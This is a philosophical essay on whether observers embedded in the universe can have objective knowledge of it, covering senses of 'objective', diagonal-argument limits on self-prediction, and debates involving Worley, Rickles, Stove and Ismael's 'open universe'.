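# Objective Knowledge for Observers Inside the World They Model

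## The question and the meanings of "objective"

The problem of the embedded observer concerns what people or machines can know about a world that contains them. Most scientists avoid it. A biologist studying cells can leave herself out of the description and lose nothing. But a description of the whole universe has to include the person describing it, along with the brain, notebooks and computers that hold the description. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have drawn incompatible conclusions from this. Some hold that nobody can have fully objective knowledge of the universe. Others reply that certain questions merely have no answer from the inside, or that the problem does not affect objectivity.

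The sceptical argument is short:

1. A model of everything must cover the person who makes it.
2. That person cannot step outside the universe and look at it from there.
3. Therefore the model is not objective.

In *The Open Universe*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael derives the first premise from the claims that the universe is everything there is and that we exist. She holds that even a dualist, who thinks that minds are not physical, should accept it, provided that people have bodies, that their actions are part of what happens, and that their thoughts affect what happens. The second premise is just as secure, since there is no place outside everything. But the conclusion does not follow from these premises alone, because they concern where the modeller is and not whether the modeller's knowledge is objective. A further premise is needed to connect the two, and its plausibility depends almost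 entirely on what "objective" means.

### Inside and outside

A model is anything that someone uses to represent something else and answer questions about it, such as an equation, a map, a computer program or a set of beliefs. It is right about a question when its answer matches the facts. A model doesn't have to replicate what it represents. A street map, for example, represents a town without reproducing its buildings. Similarly, a model of everything could describe its maker in a few lines, if those were enough to answer the questions at hand.

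An embedded observer is a physical part of the world it tries to know. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the idea in *Embedded Agency* through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only by pressing buttons and observes only as pixels on a screen. He can hold the entire game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. No fixed input and output channels separate her from it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, and her own decisions are among the facts about it. She is also smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of all of it.

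The classic picture of an observer in Alexei's position comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795. Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of every thing, and that could carry out any calculation. A single formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom, and it would know the past and the future with certainty. Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon. Laplace used the contrast with it to explain why humans need probability. He thought astronomy offered a faint idea of such knowledge, but that the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. His example was the comet of 1759, whose return Alexis Clairaut had calculated from the pull of Jupiter and Saturn.

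Laplace gave the demon no body or location, so its calculations neither use nor move any atoms. If the demon were inside the universe, it would also have to know the positions of the parts that do its calculating, and any forecast it announced would itself affect the universe. Laplace described the human mind as falling short of the demon in power, but an embedded demon would have a different problem, which more power might not solve.

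### Five senses of "objective"

In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Heather Douglas (2013) distinguished eight senses of "objectivity" and argued that none reduces to another. On her account, calling a result objective in any of these senses tells other people that they should trust it. Disputes about embedded observers depend on five senses, which only partly overlap with hers.

In the plainest sense of "objective", a claim is objective if it is true whatever anyone thinks. A room may feel hot to one visitor and cold to another, but it has one temperature. The sceptical argument does not undermine this kind of objectivity. A census taker who never leaves her country has to count herself and do all her counting from within the population, but her total can still be exactly right.

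A more demanding sense of "objective" requires a description free of any standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* sets out Thomas Nagel's three steps towards it. We first realise that our perceptions come from the action of things on our bodies. Then we realise that the qualities that cause our perceptions also act on other things and can exist when nobody perceives them, so their true nature need not resemble how they appear to us. Last, we try to form a conception of that nature that relies on no perspective. Nagel called the result the "view from nowhere", and Bernard Williams called it the absolute conception.

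The argument is stronger against this sense of objectivity, but it confuses having a location with producing content that depends on that location. The census taker counts from somewhere, but the number she writes down does not depend on where. Nobody disputes that every model has a maker with a location. To reach the conclusion, a sceptic must add that the location always affects the content and that no later correction can remove the effect. A model can include its maker without losing objectivity for that reason alone. Williams required an absolute conception to explain how it and the various perspectival views of the world are possible, and it could hardly do that without covering the people who hold those views. Douglas leaves this sense off her list because we have no way to check whether something we know is independent of all human knowers, except perhaps by meeting non-human knowers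 and comparing our knowledge with theirs.

"Objective" can also mean complete. In this sense the sceptic is right, because Emmy's size rules out a full and detailed model of her world. But leaving things out doesn't make a model subjective, just as a road atlas isn't subjective because it omits footpaths.

"Objective" can also mean certain. Embedded observers make mistakes, and they can seldom rule out that new evidence will overturn their current theory. But Alexei, who is outside his game, may also be wrong about which game he is playing. This ordinary uncertainty comes from limited evidence, which an outsider can have too.

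Lastly, people call a result objective when all competent inquirers agree on it. The argument allows such agreement among people who live in the same universe, but agreement may not be enough for objectivity. In *Physics is Ultimately Subjective*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Gordon Worley holds that what passes for objectivity in physics is very strong agreement between observers. One commenter replied by supposing that all humans happened to agree about which pictures are beautiful, and that intelligent aliens were about to arrive. The commenter would still bet far more readily that the aliens would agree with us about what some magnets and iron balls will do than that they would share our taste in pictures. If that bet is sensible, the objectivity of physics is more than human consensus.

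Worley's essay also shows how easily a writer can shift from one sense of "objective" to another. Worley rejects the view from nowhere, which is a point about standpoint. When challenged in the comments, Worley answers that we "cannot be certain" that anything is objective, which is a point about certainty. The essay's positive proposal is about agreement. Each point may be correct, but accepting the one about certainty does not commit a reader to the one about standpoint.

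### Three claims

With the senses apart, three separate theses come into view behind the single word "objective" in the argument's conclusion.

- The perspective claim: no model is free of the standpoint of whoever makes it.
- The incompleteness claim: no embedded observer can have a model that answers every question about the totality correctly, where the totality is everything that exists or happens, including all observers and their models.
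- The totality claim: for an embedded observer there is no complete, settled set of facts for a model to match.

Worley defends the first. The physicist David Wolpert proves a version of the second in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017). Ismael argues for the third. These are three different ideas, though people often treat them as stronger and weaker forms of one.

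The perspective claim does not imply incompleteness. A map that locates places by their distance and direction from the mapmaker's front door is perspectival, but it might still include every place there is. Incompleteness does not imply perspective either, because an atlas with a missing page may be free of any standpoint on the pages that remain. Neither perspective nor incompleteness implies the totality claim. A question that I cannot answer may still have a definite answer, and if the world were settled but everyone saw it from somewhere, the perspective claim would be true and the totality claim false.

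The totality claim comes closest to entailing one of the others. If some matters are not settled for an observer, the observer's model seems unable to answer every question correctly, but this follows only if questions about unsettled matters count as ones the model ought to answer. Someone who excludes those questions could accept the totality claim and still hope for a model that gets every settled fact right, and that model might describe those facts from no particular standpoint.

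### The question a computer cannot answer

Most of the formal results about embedded observers come from one kind of example. In Ismael's version, engineers load a computer with everything they know, so that anyone can ask it a factual question and read the answer on a screen. Someone then asks it, "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?"

If the screen shows "yes", the displayed answer is not "no", so "yes" is false. If it shows "no", the displayed answer is "no", so the true answer would have been "yes". A blank screen avoids falsehood but leaves the question unanswered. More data or a faster processor would not help, because displaying either answer makes the other one correct. Ismael uses the term "interference" for cases like this, where the fact represented depends on the act of representing it.

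Self-reference alone does not cause the trouble. If we ask the computer whether its next answer will be "yes", either answer will be correct, because giving it makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) draws the same contrast between the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", which leads to contradiction whether we suppose it true or not, and "This sentence is true", which does not. An important difference from the liar sentence is that the computer's question is about something as ordinary as which word lights up on a screen.

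Ismael doubts that the engineers can cleanly ban the question. If a camera records the screen, or a visitor reads it and tells a friend, questions about the recording or the visitor's report will also depend on the displayed word.

The example generalises to three computers, A, B and C, with one question about each. The question about A is "Will computer A answer this question with 'no'?", and the questions about B and C have the same form. Suppose they answer as follows.

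| | Question about A | Question about B | Question about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer A | **yes** | no | no |
| Computer B | no | **no** | yes |
| Computer C | no | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answers | no | yes | no |

The correct answers, in the bottom row, are the reverse of the entries on the diagonal, where each computer answers the question about itself. The bottom row therefore differs from A's row in the first column, from B's in the second and from C's in the third. No computer on the list gets everything right, and a longer list wouldn't help, since each new computer adds a question that it gets wrong. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that a supposedly complete list or answerer fails because one can build a case that does the opposite of what is listed or answered.

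Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, gives the general form, which needs only sets and functions. Write *f*(*q*, *m*) for the answer of computer *m* to the question about computer *q*, and *α* for the operation that swaps "yes" and "no". The row of correct answers is

*g*(*q*) = *α*(*f*(*q*, *q*)).

Now suppose that some computer *m* matched this row everywhere. On the question about itself we would have

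*f*(*m*, *m*) = *g*(*m*) = *α*(*f*(*m*, *m*)),

so swapping "yes" and "no" would leave an answer as it was. An answer like that would be a fixed point of *α*, a value that a process returns unchanged, and *α* has none. The proof depends on this. In the harmless version of the question, where the computer has to say whether it will answer "yes", the correct answer is whatever it displays. Nothing gets reversed, every answer is a fixed point, and the contradiction never arises. Yanofsky adds that the reversed entries need not lie on the diagonal, so long as every row contains at least one, and he leaves open whether self-reference is really essential.

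Georg Cantor devised the method in 1891 to prove that no list contains every set of whole numbers. Given any list of such sets, one can form a new set from each number *n* that does not belong to the *n*th set. The new set differs from every set on the list by at least one number, so it is not on the list. In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere brought Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox about sets and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem under one scheme. Yanofsky extends the scheme to Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. He regards all these results as "limitations" rather than paradoxes.

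The table guarantees only one failure for each computer. Computer C is right about A and B and wrong only about itself. Ismael likewise says that any other computer could truthfully answer the question her single machine cannot, and that the machine itself could do so at any other time. Someone inside the universe can therefore know the word on the screen, and the failure is limited to one answerer facing one question at one moment. This is enough to support the incompleteness claim, since an answerer that fails once has not answered everything. For the totality claim, Ismael also needs the premise that a fact that depends on what I am about to do is not yet there for me to know.

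## The view that all knowledge belongs to a point of view

Defenders of the view that all knowledge belongs to a point of view must show more than that every modeller is somewhere. They give several arguments that the modeller's position permanently affects the model.

### Physics and modern art

In *Physics is Ultimately Subjective*, Worley compares physics with modern art and argues that they are more alike than they seem. People disagree about blank canvases and signed toilets, whereas general relativity seems to be a good theory whether or not anyone likes it. But a canvas consists of atoms and becomes art only when someone sees it as art, and a theory of physics exists only in people's heads. In both cases a person looks at something and judges it, either by whether they like it or by whether it fits what they observe. Observation leaves people far less room to differ than taste does,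 so nearly everyone ends up with the same physics. Worley thinks they then mistake this agreement for objectivity.

Worley presents this view as a consequence of embedded agency. We are "bounded agents embedded in the world", and we always know the world through our experiences. But Alexei, outside his video game, also knows it only through a screen. If getting evidence through experience makes knowledge subjective, then his knowledge is subjective too, and being inside the world is not the reason. Emmy differs from him in her size and her effect on what she models, which bear on whether her model can be complete. A commenter on Worley's later post *The Origin of Uncertainty* (2026) concluded from embeddedness that no part of the universe can understand and predict the whole. This is the incompleteness claim, which does not imply the perspective claim.

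One forum commenter distinguishes a standard from the person who applies it. We can write the quality of an artwork as a function *A*(work, viewer) and the accuracy of a theory as a function *P*(theory, world). A human brain has to evaluate both, and may do so badly, but only *A* depends on the viewer. Similarly, a long-jump judge may misread the tape, but under the rules the medal is for the distance jumped, regardless of who measures it. The commenter adds that even taste can yield objective facts, such as how much the average human likes a painting, which does not depend on any particular viewer.

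Worley asked in reply how anyone could know that this distinction exists without evidence that came through an observer. That is a fair question about how we find out whether a theory is accurate, but it does not add a viewer to *P*. Another commenter made the stronger point that nobody can evaluate *P* directly. We can measure how well a theory predicts, but not how closely it matches reality, and rival interpretations of quantum mechanics can make the same predictions while disagreeing about what exists. This limits what physicists can claim to know, but it still gives the viewer no role, because predictive success is a relation between a theory and what happens.

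Worley replied to the commenter who had imagined aliens judging our magnets and our pictures that a taste in pictures shared by all humans would still rest on what people like, so it would resemble physics in only one respect. Worley thereby concedes that the two judgements differ in more than how much people agree. The commenter also pointed out that people disagree bitterly about how well masks or vaccines work against COVID-19, even though these questions have answers in the way that questions about magnets do. On the commenter's view, agreement is evidence of objectivity because objectivity is one possible explanation of it. Nobody has met any aliens, and their physics might use unfamiliar concepts, but the argument assumes only that their predictions about the magnets would match ours.

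Worley has since argued for a related conclusion in the book *Fundamental Uncertainty*. To know whether a claim is true, we need a test of truth, but to know whether the test works, we need another test, and so on. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. Worley holds that we can stop the regress only with assumptions we cannot justify, and that we choose ones that serve what we care about. On this view, the truth we can know depends on what we care about.

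In *Fundamental Uncertainty*, a review with the same main title as the book, Stanislav Krym (2026) accepts the uncertainty but rejects this last step. What people care about determines which parts of the world they study in detail. A fishing town will have better charts of its harbour than of its hills, but charting the harbour doesn't change its depth. Krym also thinks that evidence usually overwhelms differences in people's starting assumptions. Suppose Ana and Ben are estimating how often a coin lands heads. Ana begins as if she had already seen two flips, one of them heads, and Ben as if he had seen ten, eight of them heads, so their first estimates are 50% and 80%. After they watch 1,000 flips, 500 of them heads, Ana's estimate is 501/1002, or 50%, and Ben's is 508/1010, or about 50.3%.

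The coin is an easy case. TAG (2026), in *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, points out that real people may run out of evidence before they converge, or may never think of the best hypothesis. This means a starting standpoint can have a lasting effect where evidence is scarce. But the perspective claim requires that it always does, and Ana and Ben's estimates are already almost the same.

### Leaving the scientist out of the picture

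Other defenders of the perspective claim start from what scientists omit. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes?* (Rickles, 2022) recounts how the physicist Erwin Schrödinger compared science to Albrecht Dürer's painting of All Saints. Dürer included a tiny portrait of himself among the worshippers, which Schrödinger thought might as well be missing. Scientists similarly leave themselves out to get a picture of nature, a step Schrödinger called objectivation. The resulting picture has no colours or sounds. Schrödinger did not think instruments could replace the observer entirely, because then nobody would learn anything from them.

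This may explain why physics does not describe what it is like to see red. An omission need not distort what remains, but the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington gave a reason to suspect distortion. He likened the physicist to Procrustes, the innkeeper of Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to make them fit his bed. Anyone who measured the guests afterwards would learn the length of the bed. If physicists select the parts of nature that fit their methods, the laws they find may partly describe those methods. Yet Eddington spent his last years trying to calculate what humans contribute to physics, so that he could remove it and reveal the underlying structure. He did not finish the work. Success would have counted against the perspective claim by showing that the effect of the human standpoint can be removed.

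Heinz von Foerster thought complete objectivity was impossible in principle. He worked in cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves through feedback, and he promoted a "second-order" version in which theorists include themselves in the systems they model. He defined objectivity as "the delusion that observations could be made without an observer". Observations do need observers, but a description isn't false just because someone had to write it. A geologist can describe the Earth as it was before there were people to observe it.

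Von Foerster also argued from physiology, in a passage Rickles quotes in *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*. A nerve cell's response encodes how much stimulation there is at some point on the body, but not what caused it. The brain therefore receives only nerve impulses, never light or sound, and has to infer everything else. Von Foerster concluded that every observation depends partly on the observer. But many cells together may encode what one cell leaves out. A single pixel in a digital photograph records only the light at one point, but a few million pixels can show who was in the room. Rickles draws a milder conclusion from the passage, that we can know how things are related, which would already be a good deal of knowledge, but not their inner nature.

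In *The blind spot*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson apply a similar idea to science as a whole. They begin with cosmology. To describe the initial state of the universe, physicists would need to measure the whole system, but nobody can step outside the box to look in, "because the box is all there is". More broadly, the three writers argue that experience is present at every step of science. Scientists set aside the features of experience on which people cannot always agree, build abstract models, intervene in events, calculate what will happen and check the results against what they perceive. Scientists overlook this experience, the "blind spot" of the title, when they take their models for a view of reality as it is in itself. The idea draws on the philosophers Edmund Husserl, who called lived experience the ground of science,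 and Alfred North Whitehead, who rejected the division between perception and reality.

Frank and colleagues deny that this makes science arbitrary. They write that some models work much better than others and that we can test which, but they deny that any test shows us nature apart from our ways of seeing and acting. However, an experience can be necessary for getting a result without affecting what the result is. Somebody has to look at a thermometer to read it, but people with cold hands and people with warm hands read the same number. In Frank and colleagues' own account, scientific method starts by setting aside how things look, taste and feel, which is a way of removing such differences. Their argument is more persuasive about consciousness, which physics does not explain, though that is only a gap in what science covers.

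### The no-jootsing theorem

Rickles, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, tries to derive the limit from the nature of knowledge itself. "Jootsing" is Douglas Hofstadter's word, from "jumping out of the system", for our ability to step outside a set of rules and think about it from a wider viewpoint. Hofstadter thought that we could go on doing this without limit. Rickles argues that there is a limit, and that it would apply even to God. The argument runs roughly as follows:

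1. Knowing is a relation between a knower and something known, so it requires a separation between them.
2. A person who tries to know herself must therefore split into a part that knows and a part that is known.
3. If she turns to examine the part that knows, a new knowing part does the examining, and it too goes unexamined.
4. So nobody can know a whole that includes herself as its knower.
5. Someone who cannot know herself can know other things only in a relative way.

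Rickles compares the knower to an eye, which can see itself only in reflections. To check that a reflection is accurate, we would have to compare it with the eye from another viewpoint. Detectors raise the same problem. We can calibrate one against a second, but then we need a third to check the second.

Rickles calls the result a theorem because he deduces it from a general model of a worldview that includes both knower and known, but his argument is philosophical and does not prove a theorem in the ordinary sense. A mathematical theorem, such as Cantor's result about lists of sets, follows from stated axioms by stated rules, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept it. Rickles states no axioms, and he does not define "absolute" and "relative" knowledge precisely enough for a proof to use them. Readers can reject his premises without contradicting themselves.

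The first four steps, if they work, support the incompleteness claim. Even then, a colleague could study the part of me that is doing the knowing now, and I could study it tomorrow. The perspective claim depends on the fifth step, which is much weaker. It is unclear why my failure to know all of myself should undermine my knowledge of the Moon. Rickles answers that we hardly count as knowing something if we cannot know that we know it. Many philosophers reject this requirement. A child can know there is a dog in the room without being able to show that her eyes are reliable.

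Rickles also borrows an analogy from the physicist David Bohm. Two cameras film a fish in a tank, one from the front and one from the side. People who saw only the two screens might think they were watching two fish with strangely coordinated movements. Rickles holds that no number of screens would give them the fish itself. They could still work out from the coordination that they were seeing a single fish, much as radiologists reconstruct a solid organ from flat X-ray images. Rickles himself allows that features of our relative knowledge can support an inference to a "world beyond the loop".

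### Stove's "worst argument in the world"

The Australian philosopher David Stove thought that much reasoning of this kind rested on one bad inference. In 1985 he ran a competition to find the worst argument in the world, giving half the marks for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers endorsed it, and awarded himself the prize. Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, describes the winning argument. It holds that we can know things only as they are related to us, or under our forms of perception and understanding, or insofar as they fall under our conceptual schemes, so we cannot know things as they are in themselves. Stove parodied this by arguing that we can eat oysters only under the physiological and chemical conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves.

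The argument moves from a premise about how we know things to a conclusion about what we know. Franklin illustrates the gap between them with a calculator that displays 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. The wiring causes the display, but engineers designed the wiring to follow arithmetic, so a full explanation also has to mention that 2 + 2 is 4. If the calculator gave a wrong answer, a wiring fault alone could explain it. We cannot tell whether an answer is correct merely by learning that it came through wiring, or through a brain.

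Stove's main target was an argument by the idealist George Berkeley that nobody can conceive of a tree that exists unconceived, because to conceive of it is already to have it in mind. The notes to *The Worst Argument in the World* (2017), a light-hearted defence that ranks Berkeley's argument only "third or fourth" worst, give two formulas from the philosopher James Van Cleve. With *C* for "I conceive", they are

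∃*x*(*Cx* & ¬*Cx*) and *C*(∃*x* ¬*Cx*).

I cannot both conceive and not conceive the same thing, because that is a contradiction, but I can conceive that there is something I do not conceive. In the same way, I can believe from my own standpoint that the Moon orbits the Earth regardless of anyone's standpoint. I hold the belief from a standpoint, but that standpoint need not be part of what I believe.

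Stove's charge applies most clearly to Worley's argument that physics is subjective because theories are in heads. It also applies to Frank and colleagues when they argue that no test gives us nature in itself because experience is present in every investigation. It applies less to Eddington and von Foerster, because each describes a particular way the observer might alter the result. Not everyone who doubts our knowledge of things in themselves makes this mistake. Franklin thinks that Immanuel Kant's main arguments were different. Lovat (2017), in *The Loss of the Great Outdoors*, also defends Kant, and finds the fallacy in Quentin Meillassoux, who blames Kant for the loss of our knowledge of things as they are.

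Stove's objection removes a common argument for the perspective claim but does not show that the claim is false. Franklin admits that there is a real problem about how we get from what is inside our heads to the world outside. Some philosophers reply that we were never trapped inside, since we are in direct contact with the world, as a thermostat is. Franklin objects that our perceptual experience depends on what is in the head. Descartes appealed to God, which few philosophers now want to do. A more moderate reply is that an external world is the best explanation of our experience, just as atoms are the best explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Franklin finds this promising but calls our ignorance of what makes one explanation better than another "simply embarrassing".

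### Does the claim apply to itself?

Von Foerster's argument relies on facts about nerve cells, which scientists discovered using their own nerve cells. If we cannot trust what we learn in this way, we cannot trust his premise. The perspective claim has a more general version of this problem, because it is about every model and seems to describe how things are for everyone. If it does not depend on its defenders' standpoint, it is a counterexample to itself. Otherwise, people with a different standpoint may have no reason to accept it.

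Rickles accepts one exception, writing that the one absolute thing we can know is that we can never know the absolute. But he argued that knowledge is relative because it separates a knower from what is known, and knowing about this limit involves the same separation. If that knowledge can still be absolute, separation alone does not make knowledge relative, and he needs another reason to allow only one exception.

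Worley takes the other option in the comments on *Physics is Ultimately Subjective*, saying that any claim to objectivity can only be subjective and contingent. Worley calls the view that nothing is objective "generally correct" but doesn't claim to be certain of it, and would rather drop the word "objective" and speak of things that no observer has yet found strong enough evidence to dispute. This is consistent, but it gives the claim that all knowledge belongs to a point of view the same status as any well-supported scientific theory, which may turn out to be false but, if true, is true for everyone. Worley is therefore defending the claim that we are fallible, which most scientists already accept.

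TAG takes a position between these two. Scepticism about everything is self-defeating, but moderate scepticism is not, because some claims are much more uncertain than others. We can be fairly sure we know how to do something if we can do it. It is harder to know which of two theories with the same predictions describes what really exists, and ethical questions are at least as uncertain. A moderate sceptic can therefore trust a prediction about magnets while doubting a theory of what magnets ultimately are.

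## The view that the universe is not a complete object for those inside it

Defenders of the perspective claim argue that our standpoint affects whatever we learn about the world. Ismael's totality claim concerns what there is to learn. She holds that part of the universe is not yet there to know for someone inside it, so even unlimited evidence would not produce a complete model.

Ismael reaches this view through a puzzle about time. We assume that the hills across a valley were there before we saw them, but most of us think that next week comes into being as we live through it. Relativity, however, treats space and time as a single four-dimensional whole that contains every event, and nothing in it marks one moment as "now" for everybody. The physicist Roger Penrose thought that the apparent turning of possibilities into facts was the hardest of time's arrows to understand. Ismael proposes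 that we can understand it if we stop describing the universe as though from outside.

### Representing is a physical act

Ismael points out that thinking a thought, making a forecast and displaying a word on a screen are events with effects of their own, although philosophers often picture representation as an abstract relation between sentences and the world. If someone is representing part of the world they are in, those effects may reach that part.

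The computer asked whether its answer will be "no" affects the fact directly, since the fact is its answer. Most cases are less direct, as when an influential analyst predicts that a share will rise and it does because people buy it in response to the forecast. Ismael calls this positive interference, because representing something as true helps to make it true. In negative interference, the representation helps to make itself false. For example, a radio station announces that the coast road will be clear, and so many people drive onto it that it becomes congested.

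Ismael (2025), in *Author Response to Commentaries*, distinguishes interference from two more familiar obstacles to knowledge, ignorance and disturbance. We are ignorant of something when, for example, a wall hides it from view. Disturbance occurs when measuring something changes it. A cyclist who checks the pressure in a tyre lets out a little air while attaching the gauge, so the reading does not match the pressure a moment earlier. The tyre did have a definite pressure at that moment, and a better gauge would solve the problem. Interference occurs when the result being reported depends partly on the report, as when a pollster's forecast affects how people vote. A better forecast would not solve this problem, because it would influence voters too.

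Interference also spreads, because my beliefs affect what I do, which affects other people and objects. Roads, refrigerators and cities exist because people thought about them first, so we cannot remove everyone's thoughts from the world and leave the rest unchanged. The effects are strongest near the thinker's own body and usually weaken with distance; nothing I decide today, for example, will stop the next eclipse.

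### Why the future is open and the past is not

So far the argument treats past and future alike. Ismael gets the difference between them from thermodynamics, using the philosopher David Albert's account. A system's entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of its parts would look the same to us. Cream mixed through coffee has higher entropy than cream floating on top, because far more arrangements of the molecules look mixed. Albert starts with the laws of classical mechanics, which work equally well in both directions of time. He adds the assumptions that all microscopic arrangements compatible with what we see are equally likely, and that the universe had very low entropy in the distant past.

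Suppose we find a half-melted ice cube in a glass of warm water. Nearly all the arrangements of molecules compatible with what we see lead to more melting, so we should expect the cube to disappear. But since the laws of physics are symmetric in time, the same reasoning run backwards implies that the cube was smaller a few minutes ago and has been growing. The low-entropy past makes that history extremely improbable, so we can safely infer that the cube used to be bigger. For the same reason, we can infer from tracks in the snow which way a skier went, but we have no comparable evidence of which way the next skier will go.

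Someone might conclude that the future seems open just because we know less about it. Ismael agrees with Penrose that this is too weak, since we also feel that we can affect the future. She therefore asks what an agent should expect if she performs one action or another. Write *M* for the present observable state of the world, *L* for the low-entropy past, and *A* and *B* for walking across a beach and staying at home. If a past event *E* has left a trace in *M*, then

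*P*(*E* | *M*, *L*, *A*) = *P*(*E* | *M*, *L*, *B*).

Given the trace, her choice makes no difference to the probability of *E*, but it does make a difference to the probability of many future events. Fresh footprints on the beach, for example, are likely if she walks there and unlikely if she doesn't. On this account, the effects of an action are the records it leaves, and they lie in the future for the same reason that we can learn about the past from records.

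Ismael compares a detective with a patient. The detective suspects a robber, then the victim's husband, then the butler. The patient spends all night wavering between lifelong medication and a risky operation. The detective's changes of mind have no effect on who committed the crime, but the patient's decision determines whether she has the operation. She cannot settle the matter by collecting evidence about herself, because whatever she concludes can change what she does. If she settles on the cautious option and her partner says he knew she would, she may choose the other one out of annoyance. She also cannot be wrong about what she is deciding, since "I decide to have the operation" becomes true when she decides it. In Ismael's view, she has nothing left to predict and has to choose.

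### How much Ismael claims

Ismael concludes that, for anyone, there is no well-defined universe as a whole that already exists independently of what they do. In the abstract of her talk *The Elusiveness of Time*, Ismael (2025) calls the universe as a fixed totality of events a "mirage". She agrees with the physicist Lee Smolin that this mirage comes from taking techniques that suit only open parts of the universe and applying them to the whole.

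Ismael objects to philosophers who use the outside view to dismiss the openness of the future as an illusion. She finds no contradiction in physics, and she writes that the instability she describes "doesn't threaten objectivity or realism". An engineer can describe the computer as electricity flowing through transistors without paradox, because the limit applies only to what the computer can truthfully represent. Ismael also denies that the universe as a whole is growing or that time itself flows. Cosmologists can go on imagining that they see the universe from outside, since nothing we do will noticeably change its large-scale structure.

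In a footnote, Ismael also concedes that a model can be complete and accurate "in positive respects". The problem arises only when the model must answer every yes/no question truthfully. The computer can correctly answer which word it is about to display, and fails only when asked whether that word is "no".

The concession may be slightly too generous, because a machine that does the opposite of any prediction it is shown would also falsify a positive forecast. But if it stands, it weakens the totality claim considerably. A complete and accurate list of everything that happens looks very much like a complete set of facts, and a reader could infer the negative answers from what is missing. Ismael could reply that before I choose, several lists are equally possible, and that whichever one I adopt for my own decisions will come true. Even so, only one of them will match what happens.

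### Openness without paradox

The physicist Carlo Rovelli was one of several commentators who wanted to take the ideas in Ismael's article further. In *Comment on Jenann Ismael's "The Open Universe"*, he argues that the openness of the future does not depend on paradox. In his view, asking the computer its awkward question amounts to programming it to print "no" if it prints "yes" and "yes" if it prints "no", and a physicist can dismiss such contradictory instructions as irrelevant. He emphasizes instead that knowledge always exists in some physical thing, such as a brain or a book, which helps to determine what happens next.

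His example is a chess computer that follows deterministic rules. Before moving, it explores many ways the game could continue. Its future is open in the literal sense that the computer contains representations of many possible games, and its exploration helps determine which one is played. Ismael agrees, and adds that the program could easily calculate a game between two other players. When it tries to calculate its own game, it cannot get past its own first move without choosing that move. Two opponents see the same board, but each has to predict the other's moves and choose its own, so they can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same future move.

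The philosopher Natalja Deng relates Ismael's view to an old dispute about whether time consists of a moving present or only of events ordered as earlier and later. According to Deng, Ismael replaces both pictures with the series of views a person has from successive moments of life and the structure that all those views share. Physicists concentrate on the structure, while people making decisions concentrate on the series, but neither is complete alone. Deng also asks why the sense of being part of the universe should have a direction, or feel "relentless", and Ismael admits she has no very sharp answer.

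### Observers that do not decide

Interference alone may not make the future open. In *The practical arrow*, Price imagines angels, like those in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*, who each sit on the shoulder of a person in Berlin and try to predict what that person will do. The angel's presence flusters some people, so some predictions undermine themselves. The angel interferes with what it predicts, but it doesn't want or decide anything. Price then imagines a mind related to its own body as the angel is to the Berliner. This mind would observe itself, and its predictions would interfere with its behaviour, but it would have no sense of controlling the future.

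Ismael accepts that deliberation requires more than self-reference. She uses "agent" in a thin sense that covers even a rock, because some events are things the rock does, and she treats deliberation as a much later development. Even so, any observer whose representations affect the world can suffer interference, while only observers that make decisions have the kind of open future she describes.

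Price also thinks that Ismael has not explained why we cannot affect the past. Suppose that people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave a certain doughnut. An angel who sees a woman choose one learns something about her childhood. But the woman cannot choose a doughnut in order to have grown up in Berlin, because choosing it for that reason would break the usual link between doughnuts and childhoods. Price argues that the links physics provides between past and future work as evidence in both directions. On his view, the links towards the past break because we deliberate before we act, so the explanation has to mention the agent's own direction in time.

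Ismael answers that this direction has a physical source, since agents run on energy from their surroundings and evolved to exploit records. Price agrees that it probably does, but maintains that the explanation must still refer to this direction. He seems to be right, because the equation above includes every trace in the world, whether or not the agent knows about it. A woman who has forgotten where she grew up and found no records of it could still treat her craving as evidence. We therefore have to say something about choosing to explain why choosing the doughnut would not help.

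### Predictions from elsewhere

Another objection is that a decision may be open to the person making it but predictable to everyone else. In *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023) describe Pippa, an academic in Michigan who is considering a job in Hong Kong. While she deliberates, her friend Janet is sure that she will stay. Janet's prediction doesn't interfere with Pippa's deliberation as long as Janet keeps it to herself. More surprisingly, Pippa can pause, make the same prediction herself, then go back to deliberating and decide to stay. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller suggest that one process in her mind deliberates while another predicts the result without affecting it. If so, only the deliberating process is unable to predict the decision, and it is less clear why the future should seem open to Pippa as a whole.

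Ismael replies that predictability doesn't threaten openness. Her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant, and she is still free to order something else. Janet has to keep quiet because Pippa could prove her wrong, so the truth of the prediction depends on Pippa's choice, not the other way round. This is a good account of who controls the outcome. But if Janet is right on Monday about what Pippa will do on Friday, she is right about something, and Ismael's reply doesn't rule out that this fact already existed on Monday.

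Ismael argues separately, from relativity, that this openness is more than a lack of knowledge. Nothing travels faster than light, so some events are too distant and too recent to have affected a person yet, but may affect her later. Even under deterministic laws, knowing everything that could have reached her by now would not be enough to determine what happens to her next. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller illustrate this with a story by Larry Niven, in which the centre of the galaxy has exploded but the sky over Earth looks normal, because the deadly radiation travels as fast as any news of it.

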